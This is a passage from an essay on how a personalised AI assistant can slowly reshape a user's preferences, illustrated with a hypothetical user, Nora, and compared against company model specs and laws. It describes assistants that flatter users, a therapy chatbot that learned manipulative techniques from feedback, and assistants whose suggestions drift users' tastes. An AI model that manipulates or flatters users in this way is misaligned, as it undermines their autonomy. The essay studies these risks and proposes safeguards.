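*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* also simulates an assistant that reduces its influence when the user's values no longer suit changing circumstances. When the assistant did only this, its old picture of the user remained and later pulled the user back. This relapse disappeared when the assistant also updated its picture faster. But the simulated assistant is given the values that would suit the user's circumstances, which no real assistant has.

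Suggestions from outside Nora's profile make the overall mix less skewed and give the assistant a chance to learn that the profile is wrong. Some of these suggestions will be useless to her, and in Rossi and colleagues' simulation, more exploration led to fewer clicks.

Random suggestions also influence people. They look good in the table because Nora starts in the middle of the scale. A user who starts at 80 with the same anchor would end up at about 75.6, so the safeguard would make a contented homebody slightly less contented. A company could limit this by drawing outside suggestions from things the user once enjoyed, though that would again favour the user's past tastes.

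### Protecting the anchor

An assistant could strengthen Nora's anchor by suggesting things to do with a particular friend, reminding her to answer a message, or letting a conversation end when she has what she came for.

The evidence for this is indirect. Shi and colleagues found that people already expected more emotional support from a human listener than from an AI, and that talking to a person eased their fear of being judged. Encouraging Nora to confide in a friend might therefore help her get past that fear. No trial has tested whether an assistant's encouragement leads people to see their friends more, or whether this slows changes in their other preferences.

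Encouraging users to contact friends could also go badly. Some people confide in an AI because nobody else is available, and being told to call a friend may feel like a rejection. They might switch to a companion that never suggests it. And some friends are a bad influence, so the assistant needs to notice when a user has a reason to keep their distance.

### Asking whether the change is welcome

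None of these safeguards helps Nora notice that she has changed, so the assistant could also keep a dated record of her goals in her own words. Suppose that in the first month she writes, "I want to see live music twice a month and stay close to my friends." The assistant stores the sentence unchanged and keeps it separate from its own inferences. Every six months it shows her the sentence beside a short account of what she has been doing and asks whether she welcomes the difference.

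This takes little effort, and it would reveal changes that Nora hasn't noticed but would mind. The record shows the change, but not how much of it the assistant caused.

The bigger problem is that three years of suggestions may also have changed how Nora judges the result. She might give the same reply, that she used to waste a lot of money on gigs, whether she had made a good discovery or had only absorbed the assistant's taste.

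Waiting for users to complain has the same weakness, because it misses anyone whose standards changed along with their behaviour. According to the guidelines Sharma and colleagues used to classify conversations, distorted values may become apparent only over time, for example when someone returns to say that a value they adopted "didn't sit right" and blames the AI. People who complain like this have kept some of their old standards.

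The way the assistant asks can also affect the answer. "You see your friends less than you hoped" and "You've found a quieter routine" could describe the same year. Kanwal and Tran review research showing that people often form their preferences while answering, so wording and context change their answers. Asking at the end of a conversation is especially risky. Rahman and colleagues found a temporary shift in people's values, and they note that this matters for any system that uses a chatbot to ask about those values.

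The question would be more useful if the assistant asked it early and often, because habits may change before standards do, which would leave a period when Nora can still object. The assistant could also put the question on a separate page and let an outside body choose the wording. At the start, it could ask her which changes she would want to hear about, such as going a month without seeing a friend. Such an alert would let the earlier Nora raise a concern without giving her a veto over the later one. It would still depend on her foreseeing what might go wrong, and few people who sign up for an assistant expect to end up staying home more.

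### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced a new version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It is organised around five values, including human agency and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new part of the Spec explains how memories and past conversations should inform the model's view of what a person wants.

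In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let anyone use its models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. OpenAI also instructed the model in that version to respect users' ties with other people and not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August update that clarified how the model should relate to teenagers.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is more specific about how Claude may influence people. It allows evidence, sound argument and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, but not the exploitation of psychological weaknesses. It treats Claude being uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them as a warning sign. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it adds something to their lives. When someone relies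 on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while helping them find other sources of it.

The two documents agree on most of this. The clearest difference is that Anthropic gives a test for when reliance is acceptable, which is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. The test works for a programmer who would rather not learn to code, but in Nora's case it has the same weakness as the six-monthly question.

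Both documents also deal mainly with how a model should behave in a conversation. Nora's preferences could drift even if each of the assistant's 156 Friday suggestions were honest, kind and free of manipulation. A company would have to look at the whole series to notice the change.

Written principles don't guarantee behaviour either. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". It also reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed rules on style so that style can follow users' preferences more closely. That could be pleasant for Nora, but it also gives the assistant one more way to adapt to her. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A user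 who has slowly come to like what the assistant offers is one such case.

### What the law covers

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal techniques, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, used with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

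The ban covers some harm that a company didn't intend, and the Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission recognised that a system can learn manipulative techniques from human feedback without anyone intending it, as Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot did. The ban is much harder to apply to Nora's drift, because suggesting soup isn't a manipulative technique and it would be difficult to name the decision that harmed her.

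California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and they must have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take steps against features that encourage more use, but legislators removed that requirement.

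New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines an AI companion partly by its memory of users' preferences, so the definition fits Nora's assistant quite well if the assistant also asks her unprompted questions about her feelings. But the law mainly requires a procedure for users at risk of harming themselves and regular reminders to all users that they aren't talking to a human, which Nora has known from the beginning.

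In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that come closer to addressing the loop. The rules would bar providers from designing a service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them dependent. They would also require providers to assess how dependent users have become and step in when someone shows signs of addiction. A company would therefore have to look for an effect it may not have intended. But dependence is only part of the problem, because Nora could use her assistant for ten minutes a week and still acquire its preferences about how to spend an evening.

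None of these texts limits how far an assistant may shift its users' everyday preferences, or requires a company to measure the shift. Such a limit would be hard to enforce while nobody can observe what a user would have wanted without the assistant's influence. Requiring companies to run trials on large groups of users would be more practical. Kanwal and Tran argue that requirements should grow with a system's influence, which would place the strictest requirements on long-lived, personalised assistants.

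### Paternalism, and users who want to change

Nora might reasonably object to a software company deciding that she should go to more concerts, since adults are free to become homebodies. If she likes her evenings at home, outside suggestions, prompts about friends and questions about her old goals could all feel like nagging from someone who thinks they know better.

This objection applies to some safeguards more than others. Making the assistant less flattering, letting her edit its notes and dropping engagement rewards restrict the company and leave her free to stay in every night, but encouraging contact with friends favours one way of living. Kirk and colleagues describe the underlying conflicts as dilemmas within a single person, such as choosing between immediate and long-term well-being, or between the comfort of an AI companion and the wish to keep close human relationships. A company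 has no obvious right to resolve these dilemmas for her.

An assistant can't avoid having some effect, however, since even saying nothing about friends makes Nora more or less likely to see them. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health services shape people's preferences deliberately, and that we often approve. But Nora has very little control over the company, less than voters have over schools.

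Safeguards can also push everyone the same way. In an extension of the model in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, values chosen by the developer draw every user towards them and gradually reduce the differences between communities, even when people have little influence on each other. If millions of assistants share one idea of a healthy social life, they also push their users towards it. This is a reason to make prompts about friends optional and to ask each user what kind of contact they want.

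Some users want the assistant to change them. Nora's running coach is supposed to cause an induced shift, so a strict penalty on such shifts would punish it for succeeding. One solution is to let her exempt a particular change by naming what she wants to change, how far and for how long. For example, she could let the coach push her to run before work for six months, while the usual limits still protect her friendships and other tastes. She could cancel with two days' notice, which would give a passing bad mood time to lift before the plan ended.

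A company could abuse this kind of consent by burying a broad exemption in its terms of service. An exemption that covers one stated goal and expires on a set date is harder to abuse than a general permission to "help me grow".

The right response is less clear when Nora wants the flattery itself. She may understand exactly what a sycophantic assistant does and still prefer one after a hard day. Refusing her would be paternalistic, and she could easily find another company that would provide it. The company that makes her assistant could offer flattery as a setting that she has to turn on and that switches off after a month. She could renew it as often as she liked, although each time she would have just spent a month with the flattering version.
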